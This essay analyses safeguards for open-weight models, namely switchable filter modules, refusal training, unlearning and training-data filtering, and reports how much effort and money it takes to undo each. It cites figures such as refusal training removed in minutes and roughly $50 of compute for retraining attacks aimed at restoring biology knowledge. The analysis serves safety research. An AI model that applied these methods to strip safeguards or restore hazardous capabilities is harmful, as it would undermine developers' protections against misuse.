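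The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. On the standard question set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing would score 25%. They therefore kept 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this second version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

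Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The longest attack used 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Four such runs took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long under attack as post-training safeguards that used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

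In another test in the same study, the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that contained nothing aimed at biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about biological threats than before. Circuit breaking had therefore suppressed knowledge that the models still had, and unrelated training was enough to restore it. The filtered models had to learn that knowledge from text that contained it.

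*Deep Ignorance* also found a limit to withholding knowledge from a model. Models trained on filtered data could still use an answer when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements data filtering. No model tested resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

The results may not extend to every kind of content. The researchers suspect that filtering does little against toxic language because a model can be toxic without knowing specific facts, whereas precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents. The models were also small, were not trained as chat assistants, and were tested only against attacks the researchers thought of.

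Filtering training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks a capability, either. Bogen and colleagues describe an image model that could generate Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of the character were personal photographs. Stable Diffusion 2 still gave inappropriate results for many sexual prompts after its developer removed data. The rebuilding test depends on whether the capability is missing, and much of it remained.

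### What each kind costs to undo

A user can sometimes turn off a module by changing a documented setting. In a test, the Financial Times removed refusal training from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Undoing unlearning takes training on fewer than 100 examples, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some developers of post-training safeguards claim that their methods withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best of them lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them.

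Retraining a model whose developers filtered its training data takes much more computation, but it is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing. They assume that this attack is enough to recover the lost knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* reports only that its models resisted attacks up to that length. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text.

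The retraining text could cost far more than the computing. *Deep Ignorance* cites over $200,000 for creating the collection of questions and documents that supplied its biology material. That collection also covers other fields, and the researchers estimate that good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

Leaving data out of training does little to withhold a capability when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which predict sequences of amino acids instead of words, without viral proteins. This reduced the models' performance on viral proteins and barely affected their performance on others. Retraining on the missing protein families restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

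| Safeguard | Kind | Reported effort to undo it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter module with a documented switch | Gate | Changing a setting | Hugging Face |
| Refusal training | Suppression | Less than ten minutes | Financial Times test |
| Unlearning | Suppression | Training on fewer than 100 examples | *International AI Safety Report 2025* |
| Post-training designed to resist tampering | Suppression | Several hundred training steps | Casper and colleagues |
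| Filtered data, 6.9-billion-parameter language model | Withholding | Up to 10,000 steps, or about $50 of computing, plus the text | *Deep Ignorance*; Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtered data, 3-billion-parameter protein model | Withholding | 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, with the data available | Maiwald and colleagues |

The rows use different units and come from different models, so they give an order but not exact ratios. Recovery also took more computation in larger models. In the protein experiments, it took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 with 650 million, and 14 to 24 with 3 billion. The largest of these models had 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed at least 30 times as much computation. If this trend continues, filtering would become a stronger barrier in larger models, but the models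 tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Three kinds, or points on one scale

Going by the table, gates, suppression and withholding could simply be names for low, medium and high removal effort. Several findings support this view. A few hundred steps and 10,000 steps differ in degree, and a person with the skill and equipment for the first can usually manage the second. *Deep Ignorance* makes this point about its own result.

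Newer methods also blur the boundary between suppressing and withholding a capability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and, at intervals during training, pushed the weights away from predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression, but the knowledge was missing and the user had to supply it, so it counts as withholding under the rebuilding test. The method also made the knowledge harder to learn later, which neither definition covers.

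*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) mathematically separates the information a model's weights contain from how quickly the model can be retrained. If a developer filters out all the harmful data, the resulting weights contain no information about that particular data, but this doesn't determine how quickly the model would learn it afterwards. In the paper's experiments, adjusting some of a model's weights made it slower to retrain without removing more data or changing its outputs. This result holds for the attacks and amount of retraining tested. Knowing that a capability is withheld therefore isn't enough to predict how much retraining would restore it.

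The effort needed to regain a capability can't replace the three labels, though, because it doesn't show what the user has to add. A user adds nothing to get past a gate, may need only a few examples or some unrelated text to undo suppression, and needs material that contains the capability, or the missing part, to recover one that was withheld. The Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance* separated suppression from withholding with the same amount and type of retraining, so effort didn't explain the difference there.

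This difference matters most when protection is lost by accident. A firm that adapts a language model to its own documents can undo suppression without intending to, but it is unlikely to supply knowledge that the model never had. If the protection is a filter module, the firm can lose it just by moving the model to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists removing safety code and undoing safety training separately among the things a malicious user can do.

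Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Suppose a group spends $50,000 on data and computing to restore a withheld capability, and 10,000 people download its version. The cost averages $5 per downloader, but the group pays all of it. For the downloaders, a model with a restored capability is as easy to get as one with its refusals removed.

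Developers often use several kinds of safeguard for the same model. FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, combines filtered training data, further training against abusive images and filters in the public code. Outsiders can't tell how much each measure contributed to the resilience that Black Forest Labs reports. A downloader can remove the filters immediately, but would have to change the weights to undo the rest.

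The effort needed to remove a filter depends on who is using the model. Someone running the model at home can remove the filter with no effort, while a customer of a hosted service would have to find or build another model to avoid it. Refusal training takes about the same effort to remove for anyone who holds the weights.
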